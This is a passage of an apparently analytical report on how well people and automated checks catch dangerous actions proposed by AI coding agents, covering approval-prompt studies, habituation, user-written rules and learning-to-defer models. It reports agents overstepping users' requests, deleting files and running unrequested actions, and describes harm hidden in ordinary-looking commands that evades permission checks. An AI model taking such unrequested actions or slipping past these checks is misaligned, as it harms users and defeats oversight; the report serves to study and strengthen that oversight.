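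$$\text{refusal rate}=q(1-m)+(1-q)f$$

If one prompt in a hundred is harmful, a user who refuses 3 percent of prompts could be catching every harmful command and wrongly refusing about 2 percent of the good ones, or catching none and wrongly refusing about 3 percent. The refusal rate does limit the catch rate. If a fraction q of prompts is harmful, users can catch at most 0.03/q of them, which is 30 percent when a tenth of prompts are harmful. Anthropic gives no base rate, but it considers most prompts routine and safe, and if 3 percent or less are harmful, users could be catching all of them.

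The rise in the approval rate from 93 to 97 percent is also hard to interpret. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and others had switched to auto mode, which replaces most prompts with an automated check. Both changes affect which prompts appear and who sees them, so the rate could rise without anyone becoming more careless.

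The rejected plans show that users don't accept everything Claude proposes, but people may reject a plan because they want something else, not because they spotted a danger. In the developer survey by Wu and colleagues, 65 percent stepped in when an agent misunderstood the task and 54 percent when it chose a wrong or overcomplicated approach. Only 34 percent stepped in because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Users can easily see a misunderstanding in a plan, but usually not in a single command.

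The survey also supports Anthropic's suspicion that people skim. Sixty-four percent of the developers said they often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. For individual kinds of action, the share ranged from 21 percent for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36 percent for using the internet or connected tools. Developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code were almost as likely to skim at least one kind of action, at 61 percent. Of those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 percent said they did this, compared with 43 percent of those who didn't, and the gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. These are self-reports, though, and nobody recorded whether the approved actions were harmful.

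### One dangerous command per session

To measure how often people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the evaluation concerned permission prompts. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one prompt, though approving it ran nothing dangerous. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused, with a range of roughly 12 to 16 percent after allowing for sampling error.

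Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 percent. Anthropic also counted the cases where the testers and auto mode disagreed, and the other counts follow by subtraction.

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The most important result in this table for deferral is that the testers caught only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the check allowed. That is 5 percent, compared with 15 percent of the commands the check blocked. If the testers had been equally good at every command, they would have caught about 16 of the 116. Having a tester review the commands that the check allowed would therefore have raised the catch rate only from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. The camera-trap participants also did worst on the images that the model got wrong. However, Anthropic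 does not say how many different commands it used. If the 116 were a few commands repeated many times, the overlap between what the testers missed and what the check missed could be due to chance.

Testers also did worse in longer sessions. They refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early on and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the check's block rate stayed flat.

### The cost of asking these reviewers

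The invented example from the start of the report can now use a measured miss rate. As before, one action in a hundred is harmful, and the losses are 1000 for a harmful action (H), 5 for a blocked good one (B) and 1 for a review (c). The average loss per action is therefore 10 for acting without asking and 4.95 for refusing. Anthropic gives no false refusal rate for the testers, so the example keeps the assumed 10 percent.

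| Reviewer | Miss rate | Expected cost of asking |
|---|---|---|
| Careful reviewer (invented) | 5% | 2.0 |
| Testers early in a session | about 83% | 9.8 |
| All testers | 86.4% | 10.1 |
| Testers after 50 or more prompts | about 95% | 11.0 |

Refusing outright is the best choice with the testers, and asking, which was the best with the careful reviewer, is the worst. The small difference between asking and acting means little, since a false refusal rate of 3 percent would lower the loss from asking to 9.8, though the loss from refusing would still be half that.

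A different level of risk would not help. Asking has its best chance where acting and refusing cost the same, because that is where the agent gains most from a second opinion. At that point both cost HB/(H + B), and asking costs that amount times (m + f), plus c. So asking can be the best choice at some level of risk only if

$$\frac{HB}{H+B}\,(1-m-f)>c$$

For the careful reviewer, the left side is 4.2, well above the burden of a review, which is 1. For the testers it is only 0.18, so an agent with reviewers like them should never ask. It should act when the chance of harm is below about 0.5 percent and refuse when it is higher. Even if the testers never refused a good command, the left side would be 0.68, still below 1.

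The result depends on the invented losses. If the loss from blocking a good action were 50 instead of 5, asking would be best again, but only for chances of harm between about 4.3 and 4.8 percent.

An automated check changes the comparison more than any of this. On the same assumptions, a check that misses 11 percent of harmful actions and wrongly blocks 0.4 percent of good ones would produce an average loss of about 1.1 per action, plus the cost of computing. The 0.4 percent comes from Anthropic's spring tests on its employees' ordinary work, not from the tester study, so it may not be valid to combine the two rates. Still, the check would have to be several times worse before refusing everything produced a smaller loss.

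### How far to trust the 13.6 percent

The testers did not own the code. A developer whose own files are at stake has more reason to read a command and knows better what the project can do without. Knowing that they were in an evaluation might have made the testers more careful, or it might have made them less careful because they realized nothing could really go wrong. Lack of ownership probably doesn't explain the whole result. The volunteers in the study by Hossain and colleagues had no stake in the invoices and calendars they reviewed either, and they refused 45 percent of unsafe actions with only a short description of each. But they knew that their task was to approve or refuse actions, and half of the actions they reviewed were unsafe.

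The missing false refusal rate is a more serious gap, because without it nobody can tell whether instructing reviewers to be stricter would make these prompts worthwhile. Suppose the testers refused 3 percent of ordinary prompts, as Claude Code users do. Under the standard model from signal detection theory, they could catch half of the dangerous commands only by also refusing about 22 percent of the good ones. Even at the best level of strictness, asking them would lead to a loss of 5.4, which is more than the loss from refusing outright. If they refused only 1 percent of ordinary prompts, that would mean they were better at telling the two apart, and the loss at the best level of strictness would be about 4.6, slightly less than from refusing outright.

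The decline over a session is less well supported than the overall figure. Anthropic says the swap came partway through, but doesn't say it chose the position at random. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early rate of 17 percent and the late rate of 5 percent come from different people. Testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have had longer tasks or clicked faster. The late group was also small. Given the overall rate of 13.6 percent, it had at most about 300 testers if no group did better than the early one, so its 5 percent would represent at most about 15 refusals.

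Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome. It published the study in the post that announced auto mode as the default for most individual and team plans, and a low human score helped to justify that decision. Its spring account was more cautious, calling auto mode "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully reviews every action. In that account, auto mode's check missed 17 percent of 52 real actions in which Claude had overstepped what the user wanted. With so few actions, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. Employees had refused some of the 52 actions, so some reviewers do catch this kind of overstepping.

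The August post offers some support from real use. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes work, where mistakes do the most damage. The harm was also graded by a model rather than a person. Finally, the percentages cover only flagged sessions, so if the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, that alone would lower its percentage.

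Outside reaction has focused on the check. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison accepted that constant approval requests don't produce safe behaviour. He pointed to the 11 percent of commands that the check let through and asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a web page or file take over an agent. He would rather run agents without access to anything they could badly damage. An independent evaluation, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, used deliberately ambiguous tasks and found a miss rate well above Anthropic's figure of 17 percent.

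*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared auto mode and five other existing systems on 682 tasks and found harm in 14.8 to 21.2 percent of them, depending on the system. When the researchers hid the harm in code that an ordinary-looking command would run, the range rose to 35.3 to 94.1 percent. Their own system cut the figure to 7.8 percent by first running each command in an isolated copy and judging the observed effects.

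Neither evaluation repeated the experiment with people. The hidden-harm result suggests that the 13.6 percent catch rate could be too high for some real commands, since Anthropic's testers only had to recognize a danger visible in the text. The rate is probably too low for developers who know their project and read each prompt. But in the invented example, it would have to be about 65 percent, nearly five times as high, before asking became better than refusing.

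### Tiredness, habituation and rare targets

Tiredness is one possible cause of the fall from 17 to 5 percent. Psychologists call the loss of detection over time on a monitoring task a vigilance decrement, and a break should reverse it. Another possible cause is habituation, which means answering a repeated prompt by reflex. It can happen to someone who is wide awake, and a break may not help, though a prompt that looks different might. A third possible cause is the rare-target effect, in which people miss a larger share of targets when targets make up a smaller share of what they see.

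After 50 prompts, a tester has worked longer, clicked the same button more often and seen more evidence that the prompts are harmless, so the study can't separate the three explanations. An experiment could separate them by giving one group of testers a rest, showing another a redesigned prompt and planting dangerous commands more often for a third. The answer matters to designers because deferral rules that model a reviewer's fatigue would be wrong for someone who misses dangerous commands because they rarely appear.

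The best field evidence on habituation comes from code review. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI agents' pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code). They compared each reviewer's early and late decisions, 11,429 in all. Approvals rose from 27.9 percent in the first tenth of a person's reviews to 42.4 percent in the last tenth, and comments on the code fell by 22 percent. The reviews were spread over up to six months, so fatigue on a single day can't explain the change.

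Reviewers may have approved more of the agents' code because they had good reason to trust it. Several of the agents were updated during those months, and Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality. They lean towards habituation because the reviewers who became more approving also cut their comments the most, but a reviewer with good reason to trust an agent would also write fewer comments. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers had not become more lenient generally. A code review is also a much longer task than a permission prompt, so the findings may not apply to permission prompts.

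Research on rare targets is older and more extensive. Most of it uses visual search, such as looking for a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. In each, people searched both when about half of the images contained targets and when 30 percent or fewer did. When targets were rare, people were much more willing to answer that there was none (Hedges' g = −1.80, 95 percent interval −2.14 to −1.46). Their ability to tell targets from other objects did not reliably change. Smaller studies found larger effects, which is a sign of publication bias, so the true shift may be smaller.

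*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates of 40 percent or more for untrained observers when targets appear in a tenth of the images or fewer. Training does not remove the effect, which researchers have also found in radiologists and airport screeners, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

The effect also appears when people judge a single item, as permission prompts require, rather than search for a target. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) analysed an experiment in which students classified images of blood cells as cancerous or not. When 10 percent of the cells were cancerous, the students missed an average of 51.1 percent of the cancerous ones. When 90 percent were cancerous, another group of students raised too many false alarms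 instead. Both groups judged the same number of images, so tiredness can't explain why they made opposite errors.

Some of this shift is reasonable. If dangerous commands are rare, an ambiguous one is probably safe. A reviewer who wants to keep losses low should refuse a prompt with content o when

$$\frac{\Pr(o\mid\text{harmful})}{\Pr(o\mid\text{legitimate})}>\frac{(1-q)\,B}{q\,H}$$

The left side measures how strongly the prompt points to harm. In the invented example the right side is about 0.5, so the reviewer should refuse even a prompt that is somewhat more typical of legitimate actions than of harmful ones. For a reviewer who only wants to be right as often as possible, both errors are equally bad and the right side is 99. The two thresholds differ by a factor of 200, the ratio of H to B. People who adjust for how rare harm is but forget how much worse it is than a needless refusal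 will approve far too many actions.

Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in experiments that told people after every answer whether they were right, and they warn that such experiments may overstate the problem for jobs without that feedback. Developers who use coding agents get some feedback, but less than people in those experiments. Nobody tells them whether each approval was correct, but each approved command that runs without trouble is a small confirmation that approving it was fine.

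A simple change of threshold does not explain all of the evidence. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls and regularly asked them whether they were thinking about the task. Targets appeared in 10 percent of the trials for some participants and 50 percent for others. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the difference in misses. If that holds for permission prompts, rarity and inattention are hard to separate, because a long run of harmless commands makes the mind drift. The galaxy experiment by Pesenti and colleagues found the opposite of a rare-target effect, probably because people expected a more even mix. That explanation should not apply to developers, who hardly expect half of their commands to be dangerous.

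If each person is more likely to miss a target than to catch it, adding people to a majority vote makes the group miss more targets. When 10 percent of cells were cancerous in the blood-cell study, a majority vote of seven students missed more of them than a single student did. If three independent reviewers each caught 13.6 percent of dangerous commands, a majority vote would catch only 5 percent. Letting any one reviewer block a command would raise the catch rate to about 36 percent, but would also multiply the false refusals.

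Planting test cases among the real ones looks more promising. Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment on a platform where people label medical images and get feedback on some of them. A fifth of the images without feedback showed cancerous cells. When half of the images with feedback showed them, rather than a fifth, people missed fewer cancerous images. Earlier work tested seven remedies for missed targets in visual search. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and these also increased false alarms. An agent's developer could plant harmless imitations of dangerous commands and tell users immediately whether they answered correctly. Anthropic chose instead to ask people for permission less often.

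### A game with many threats

In more than 40,000 runs of Alex Wauters's browser game, about 34 percent of the commands were threats, and the average player missed one in three of them, according to scalex.dev. Players therefore caught roughly 66 percent of the threats, nearly five times the rate of Anthropic's testers.

One reason to expect this is that threats are much rarer in everyday work than in the game, as Wauters warns. The game also differed in other ways. Its players knew they were supposed to catch threats, they lost points for mistakes, and many probably played because they were interested in security. But they were also timed, which should have made them do worse.

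Some of the players' success came from blocking too many commands. About 35 percent caught every threat in their run, but only 21 percent did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. Seven percent approved every command. A run had only about ten decisions, so catching every threat often meant catching three or four.

Misses fell over the first few commands of a run and rose towards the end. Wauters suggests that players may have grown tired, or may have rushed to fit in a few more commands before time ran out. Rushing seems more likely in a game this short.

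Even these alert players would barely justify asking in the invented example. If they miss one in three dangerous commands and wrongly refuse 10 percent of safe ones, asking has an expected loss of 4.8, just under the 4.95 for refusing. If they wrongly refuse 20 percent, the loss from asking rises to 5.3, which is worse than refusing. Wauters does not give an average false refusal rate, so we can't tell which figure is closer to the players' actual rate.

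### Damage without a prompt

These catch rates apply only when a prompt appears and a person answers it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* covers 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, of agents misusing files. The user's part in approving actions contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. These 80 reports overlap slightly with the 31 described earlier, in which prompts gave the user too little information.

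The 80 cases contain no evidence about how well people judge prompts, because the users never saw one. The reports as a whole cannot provide a catch rate either, because people report an agent that wiped their files, but hardly anyone reports a command they refused. Many of the reports also describe weaknesses that had not yet harmed anyone.

Permission systems as a whole miss a larger share of harmful actions than people reading prompts do, because some sessions skip the prompts. In Anthropic's usage data, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts, and 62 percent of users had at some point used that mode or told Claude to stop asking about shell commands. If a quarter of harmful actions occur in sessions without prompts, and people catch 13.6 percent of the rest, they catch about 10 percent overall.

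Automatic approvals are also a problem for any system that learns from its users' past decisions. If the log does not separate them from approvals a person gave, the system will treat a setting that somebody switched on months ago as hundreds of separate human judgements.

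## What happened when everyday users were asked less often

Ting Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* compared people who wrote their own permission rules with people who were asked to approve every action. Those who wrote rules got about 40 percent fewer prompts, but they let more unrequested actions through. This is not what we would expect if people approved bad actions because they got too many prompts. Anthropic's testers did catch fewer dangerous commands late in long sessions, but Anthropic did not vary how often it asked them.

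### One simulated day, three arrangements

Yan analysed the decisions of 113 people in the United States who did not work in software. Each supervised an imaginary assistant through a scripted day of email, travel to an airport and trip planning. The assistant proposed 18 actions. The user's tasks required 11 of them, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond the request. For example, the assistant offered to buy a $25 lounge pass, read the user's private messages and permanently delete an old timesheet.

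One group chose whether to allow or deny each action. For a second group, a language model had already checked which actions fitted the request. It let eight required actions run and left ten actions for the person to decide, including all seven cases of overreach. A third group set rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. If they chose "ask", they were prompted whenever that kind of action came up. Five required actions fell outside the four kinds and ran automatically.

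| | Approve every action | Model review | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Required actions completed | 94.1% | 96.9% | about 98% (first 16 people) |
| Time spent deciding | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s, including writing the rules |

The 98 percent figure is calculated from the differences Yan gives for the first 16 people in the rules group. For all 35, completion was at most 97 percent, because "never" rules blocked 11 of their 385 required actions.

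After adjustment for the action and the order of presentation, the rules group blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group that approved every action (95 percent interval, 8.1 to 32.1). The gap between rules and model review was 14.5 points but was no longer statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. The rules did not clearly save time. People still felt about equally in control under all three arrangements.

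Yan recruited 19 of the 35 rule-writers later, without random assignment, to bring the group closer in size to the others. This doesn't explain the result, since the gap was even larger, at 25.0 points, among the people Yan had assigned at random. But those people were split into groups of 34, 44 and 16. If Yan assigned people in equal shares, chance would produce a split that uneven only about once in 600 tries. Some people may have given up on the rules version, and those who stayed may have been different from those who quit.

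### Most rules only postponed the decision

People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. As a result, they were prompted about 199 of the 245 overreach actions and approved 133 of them. Another 15 ran under "allow" rules. Of the 148 overreach actions that ran, people had approved 90 percent at a prompt.

The rules themselves did little harm. The rules group approved 67 percent of the 199 prompted actions, compared with an approval rate of about 40 percent in the group that saw every action. At that lower rate, the rules group would have blocked roughly 61 percent of all overreach, slightly more than any other group.

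Part of that difference could come from which prompts people saw. Someone who distrusts an assistant with private messages may set that rule to "never" and get no prompts about them, so those who do get prompts are more likely to say yes. But this can't explain the overall result, which includes the actions that "never" rules blocked. In the rules group, 60 percent of all overreaching actions ran, compared with 40 percent when people were asked about every action.

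The four kinds of action were also broad. "Never spend money" would have blocked the lounge pass, but also the ride to the airport. People write firmer rules when they can be specific. In the study by Li and colleagues, 16 people each wrote three limits in their own words, such as sending email only to addresses at one company, and the software correctly enforced 45 of the 48. However, those people had to state a limit, while the people in Yan's study could choose "ask". Even for private information, where "never" would have blocked two cases of overreach and no required action, 23 of Yan's 35 rule-writers chose "ask". That was reasonable, because they could not have known in advance that "never" would block no required action.

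### Would fewer prompts alone have helped?

Comparing model review with asking people about every action is a better test of whether the number of prompts affects their decisions, because both groups saw all seven overreach actions. Model review removed only prompts for required actions. If those prompts had been using up people's attention, the model review group should have refused more overreach. That group approved 46 percent of it, compared with 40 percent in the group asked about every action, which saw 18 prompts.

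The difference of about 6 points could easily be chance. Judging by the width of Yan's other intervals, the true effect of model review could be anywhere from 6 points more overreach blocked to 17 points less, so a large benefit is unlikely in a session this short.

Two other features of model review should have made people more careful. They knew the assistant would ask when it was unsure, so each prompt was a mild warning. Overreach also made up seven in ten of their prompts, compared with about four in ten for the group that saw everything, and people usually miss fewer targets when targets are common. The model review group also spent longer on each prompt, about 12 seconds compared with 8, although overreach may take longer to consider than a routine calendar entry.

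These results don't show that a large number of prompts is harmless, because eighteen prompts in about 11 minutes are probably too few to tire anyone or create a habit. In the group asked to approve every action, people allowed the three afternoon overreach actions 35 percent of the time and the three evening ones 21 to 35 percent of the time. That shows no sign of growing leniency, though the evidence is weak because the actions differed. If these people were not tired, asking them less often could not have reduced their fatigue. An experiment on the number of prompts would need sessions with dozens or hundreds of them, and the same test actions for both groups.

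The 40 percent approval rate also includes actions people may have wanted, because Yan counted any action the task did not require as overreach. When people saw every action, 88 percent approved the assistant's call to the airport about their flight. Similarly, someone offered travel insurance for $12 may decide to buy it. The money, messages and files were imaginary, so a wrong approval had no consequences.

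### Does writing a rule make approval easier?

The rules group had the highest approval rate for each of the seven overreach actions. When the assistant asked to read private messages, for example, 17 of the 23 rule-writers who got a prompt approved it, compared with 12 of the 34 people who were asked about every action.

One possible explanation is that writing rules makes people feel they have already dealt with the risk. They might then see a prompt as proof that their rule is working, and approving it as the last step of a procedure they designed. Choosing "ask" may also commit people to the idea that such actions are sometimes acceptable. These explanations are conjecture, and the study cannot establish the reason because Yan's arrangements differed in when people decided, how broad each decision was and which prompts they saw.

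A further experiment could test whether writing rules led people to approve more overreach. Two groups would see all 18 prompts, but one would first write rules that the software then ignored. If the rule-writers still approved more overreach, writing the rules would be the cause. If they didn't, the selection of prompts would be a more likely explanation.

### Removing prompts by limiting the damage

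Developers can also reduce prompts by restricting what an agent can do. A sandbox is an isolated environment where an agent can work without reaching the rest of the computer. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites a figure from Anthropic that letting actions inside a sandbox run automatically cut Claude Code's prompts by 84 percent. If its limits are set correctly, a sandbox gives protection even when a tired user doesn't read the next command.

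Narrow permissions work in a similar way. In the study by Li and colleagues, 41.9 percent of the agent's actions ran without a prompt because they stayed within limits the user had already approved. The software asked again when an action went beyond those limits. The study didn't measure how well people judged the remaining prompts, and given Yan's result, we can't safely assume that people judged them better because there were fewer.

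### What repeated approvals record

An agent can also prompt the user less often by learning from past answers and no longer asking about actions the user always approves. This works only if the approvals reflect what the user wants.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, give reasons to doubt it. Between June and August 2026, they interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents. They then surveyed 115 others to see whether they recognized the same patterns. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 48 percent said they read requests carefully, 34 percent said they had become less careful over time, and 21 percent said they approve by default. One interviewee described repeatedly getting similar requests until "I stopped caring". Another said they would not read anything if they had three hours left to deliver something.

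Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or time pressure rather than a preference. They relied on self-reports from volunteers recruited through professional contacts and social media, and did not compare any approval with what the person wanted. Some repeated approvals surely reflect earned trust. About a third of the survey's respondents said they watch an agent less closely once it has proved reliable.

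Before the simulated day in Yan's study, people said whether an assistant should do certain things automatically, ask first or never do them. The rules group later got prompts for 56 overreach actions that matched something they had said an assistant should never do, and they approved 24 of them. They may have changed their minds when they saw the details. But a system that learned from the approvals would have recorded the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier.

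Even a lasting permission can be a poor record of what a user wants to allow. Thirteen of the 16 people in Li's study said they used "Always Allow" just to stop the prompts.

A short calculation shows how little an approval rate reveals. Suppose a user reads a share r of the prompts, approves a share a of those, and approves all the others unread. Then

$$\text{approval rate}=(1-r)+r\,a$$

A user who reads every prompt and approves 95 percent of them has the same approval rate as one who reads a tenth of the prompts, rejects half of those, and approves the rest unread. A system that uses only the approval rate would stop asking both users equally soon.

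Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026) built Hedwig, a coding agent that learns in this way. After each decision, it updates an estimate of whether the developer would approve a similar action. Five approvals on a file make it less likely to ask about that file again, and an approval rate of at least 90 percent leads to fewer check-ins generally. Claude Code users accepted 93 percent of permission prompts in spring 2026, so on average they would exceed that rate. As safeguards, developers can set limits that approvals never override, and can withdraw trust from one part of a project. Hedwig also records how carefully they review changes, which could help separate considered approvals from reflexive ones.

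Shukla and colleagues tested Hedwig on invented decision histories for two developers, one cautious and one permissive. Hedwig asked the cautious developer more often. The decisions matched each developer's preferences by design, so the test could not show what Hedwig learns from a tired user.

A model that perfectly predicted people's data-sharing choices would also reproduce their mistakes. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) asked 203 people which personal data an assistant could share with other software, then trained a model to predict their lasting choices. The model was right 85.1 percent of the time, compared with about 69 percent for always predicting "share". But this score measures agreement with people's choices, and people often chose to share data the task didn't need. When they wrongly believed the data was necessary, they shared it about 78 percent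 of the time.

The same study found that people often made consistent choices within one area of life, such as entertainment or home devices, which makes it possible to predict them. But consistency is weak evidence of a real preference, because someone who approves everything without reading it is also perfectly consistent.

Refusals can mislead a learning system too. One practitioner whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed refused several requests, and the agent then continued the task another way. The practitioner could not tell whether the new method respected the limits they had meant to set. A user who denies a request may mean to rule out one command or the whole approach, and the log entry is the same in both cases.

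Yan suggests using repeated approvals only to propose a rule, which the user then confirms. For example, after the user approves several messages to one person, the assistant could offer to stop asking about that recipient and keep asking about new ones. The user would at least see what the assistant had inferred. But the proposal is another prompt, and people who approve by reflex may accept it without reading it.

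## Estimating how accurate a particular reviewer is

A deferral rule depends on the probability that the reviewer is right, which can't be estimated from an approval log alone because the log only records what the reviewer decided. Hedwig, for example, uses past approvals to predict what a developer will approve, and it would make the same predictions whether those approvals were wise or careless. Methods that estimate a reviewer's accuracy, called expert models, require cases with known right answers.

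The simplest expert models give each person a single accuracy estimate, and the most detailed make a separate estimate for every person and case. The models in this section treat accuracy as stable over time.

### From one rate to a confusion matrix

*In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer* (2023) explains that the fixed penalty for declining in Chow's reject option plays the same role as an expert whose accuracy is known and is the same in every case. Zhang and colleagues simulate experts with a single error rate at any given time. An expert with error rate η gives the right answer with probability 1 − η and otherwise picks one of the K − 1 wrong answers at random.

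An approval request has only two possible answers, so this model sets both the miss rate and the false refusal rate to η. When harm is rare, this assumption can be badly wrong. Suppose one action in a hundred is harmful, and a reviewer misses 86.4 percent of the harmful actions, as Anthropic's testers did, and wrongly refuses 3 percent of the harmless ones. This reviewer is wrong on only 3.8 percent of all actions, so a one-rate model would put the miss rate at 3.8 percent too. In the invented example, it would estimate the loss from asking at 1.6, when the actual loss would be 9.8.

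A confusion matrix avoids this mistake by giving the chance of each answer separately for each right answer. For approvals, it contains the two error rates used throughout:

| | Reviewer refuses | Reviewer approves |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful action | 1 − m | m |
| Legitimate action | f | 1 − f |

If C_kk is the chance that the reviewer answers correctly when the right answer is k, the reviewer's chance of being right on a case x is

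$$\Pr(M=y\mid x)=\sum_k \Pr(y=k\mid x)\,C_{kk}$$

*Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts* (2025) estimates a confusion matrix from real people's answers to 1,200 photographs in 16 categories. There are roughly 7,200 answers, about six per photograph, but a matrix of this size has 240 separate numbers to estimate, compared with only two for an approval matrix.

The matrix still uses one miss rate for all harmful actions, although players of Wauters's game missed dangerous commands hidden in scripts nearly twice as often as other attempts to send data out. A developer could use a separate row for each kind of harm, but would then need enough examples of each.

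*No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) scores each person only on past cases from the categories that the model rates as plausible for the current case. If those categories are cat and dog, a person's record with trucks doesn't count. People have usually judged only a few test cases, so the scores are coarse and often tie. The method would also add nothing for a simple approval, where the only categories are "harmful" and "legitimate". If both are plausible, a person's score is just their overall accuracy.

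### Adapting to a new reviewer

Learning to defer goes further and estimates the reviewer's accuracy from the details of each case. This takes many labels. *Probabilistic Learning to Defer* states that the standard version requires every expert to label the whole training set. The estimates also apply only to the people who supplied the labels. If a radiologist from another hospital fills in for a day, the system still defers as if the usual radiologist were there.

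*Learning to Defer to a Population* (Tailor, Patra and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that adapts to a new person from a small sample of their decisions, called a context set. Each item in the set is a case with its right answer and the person's answer. A doctor could provide a context set by diagnosing a few old cases before a shift. The deferral rule stays the same, except that the reviewer's chance of being right now depends on who the reviewer is. Since the classifier's accuracy doesn't depend on the reviewer, the system can keep the same classifier for everyone and adapt only its decision to defer.

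To estimate the reviewer's chance, a neural network γ converts each of the B items in the context set into a list of numbers. The average of these lists is a summary of reviewer e:

$$\psi_e=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\gamma(x_b,\,y_b,\,m_b)$$

Here m_b is the person's answer to case b. The part of the system that decides whether to defer receives this summary along with the new case. The system trains on answers from several experts, each with their own context set. Training follows Mozannar and Sontag's method, except that the score of "defer" also depends on the summary, so the system can learn which records are associated with good answers on other cases.

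A plain average gives every past decision equal weight, even if the person is excellent at one kind of case and poor at the rest, so Tailor and colleagues also built a version that gives more weight to past decisions on similar cases. If the new case is a photograph of a car, the person's earlier answers about cars matter most.

They compared this approach with fine-tuning, which trains a system for the average expert and then trains it for a few more steps on the new person's context set. Fine-tuning is simpler but slower to adapt. In one test with 5,000 images, predictions took 248 seconds with fine-tuning and 15 seconds with the summary.

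### Results with simulated experts

All of the experts in these experiments were simulated. The first experiment had three, who were right 1, 80 and 95 percent of the time. In one group of cases, the two answers were equally common and the classifier could only guess. A system trained for the average expert used the same rule for every expert, so it deferred too often to the worst expert and too rarely to the best. The adaptive system never deferred to the worst expert, and it deferred to the best expert on every case in that group.

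Tailor and colleagues then used photographs of objects, traffic signs and skin lesions. Each simulated expert was always right on one category (five for traffic signs). On the others, the expert knew the answer with probability p and otherwise guessed. The system was trained with ten experts and tested with five new ones. When p was 0.1, the experts had very different strengths, and the adaptive system was clearly better at choosing when to defer. As p rose to 0.95, the experts became nearly identical and the advantage shrank.

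The value of adapting therefore depends on how much real reviewers differ, which simulations can't establish. The advantage was also less reliable when the system could defer only a limited number of cases. Under that limit, the version with the summary did as well as the average-expert system on traffic signs and skin lesions only when the experts were most diverse.

The context sets in the image experiments had only 50 to 140 items, and sets that small would create another problem for approvals. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, about 95 percent of 50-item samples from a reviewer's ordinary work contain no harmful actions. Those samples can help estimate the reviewer's false refusal rate but not the catch rate.

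The system also needs a sensible default for a reviewer with no record. When Tailor and colleagues removed the context sets, their system decided nearly 99 percent of cases itself. They consider this safe because the system has no information about the expert. The same default could be dangerous in an agent, because deciding for itself often means running the command. A developer would have to make the agent drop risky actions when it has no information about its reviewer.

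Tailor and colleagues suggest that a system could instead describe a reviewer by facts such as years of practice or certifications. The coding studies give little reason to rely on this, because their results conflict on whether experienced programmers judge code better. The method also assumes that new reviewers come from the same population as those in the training data, so a system trained on professional developers might misjudge how accurate ordinary users are.

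### A Bayesian estimate for each category

*Expert-Agnostic Learning to Defer* (2025), or EA-L2D, replaces the learned summary with a count of right answers in each category. It starts from a uniform prior, which treats every accuracy between 0 and 1 as equally likely, and updates it with the context set. If a person gets s of n cases in a category right, the updated estimate, called the posterior, is

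$$\theta\sim\text{Beta}(1+s,\;1+n-s),\qquad \text{mean}=\frac{1+s}{2+n}$$

Suppose a reviewer refuses 3 of 4 actions known to be harmful. The posterior for the catch rate is Beta(4, 2), with a mean of 0.67 and a 95 percent interval of about 0.28 to 0.95. In the invented example, asking is better than refusing outright only if the catch rate is above about 65 percent. The posterior probability that the rate is above that threshold is 56 percent, so four decisions are far too few to tell which option is better.

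The choice of prior can reverse the decision. With the uniform prior, the expected loss from asking is 4.8, just under the 4.95 for refusing. If the prior instead has a mean of 13.6 percent, the catch rate of Anthropic's testers, and counts as much as ten earlier observations, the same four decisions give a posterior mean of 0.31, and the expected loss from asking rises to 8.4. Which prior is better depends on whether this reviewer resembles those testers.

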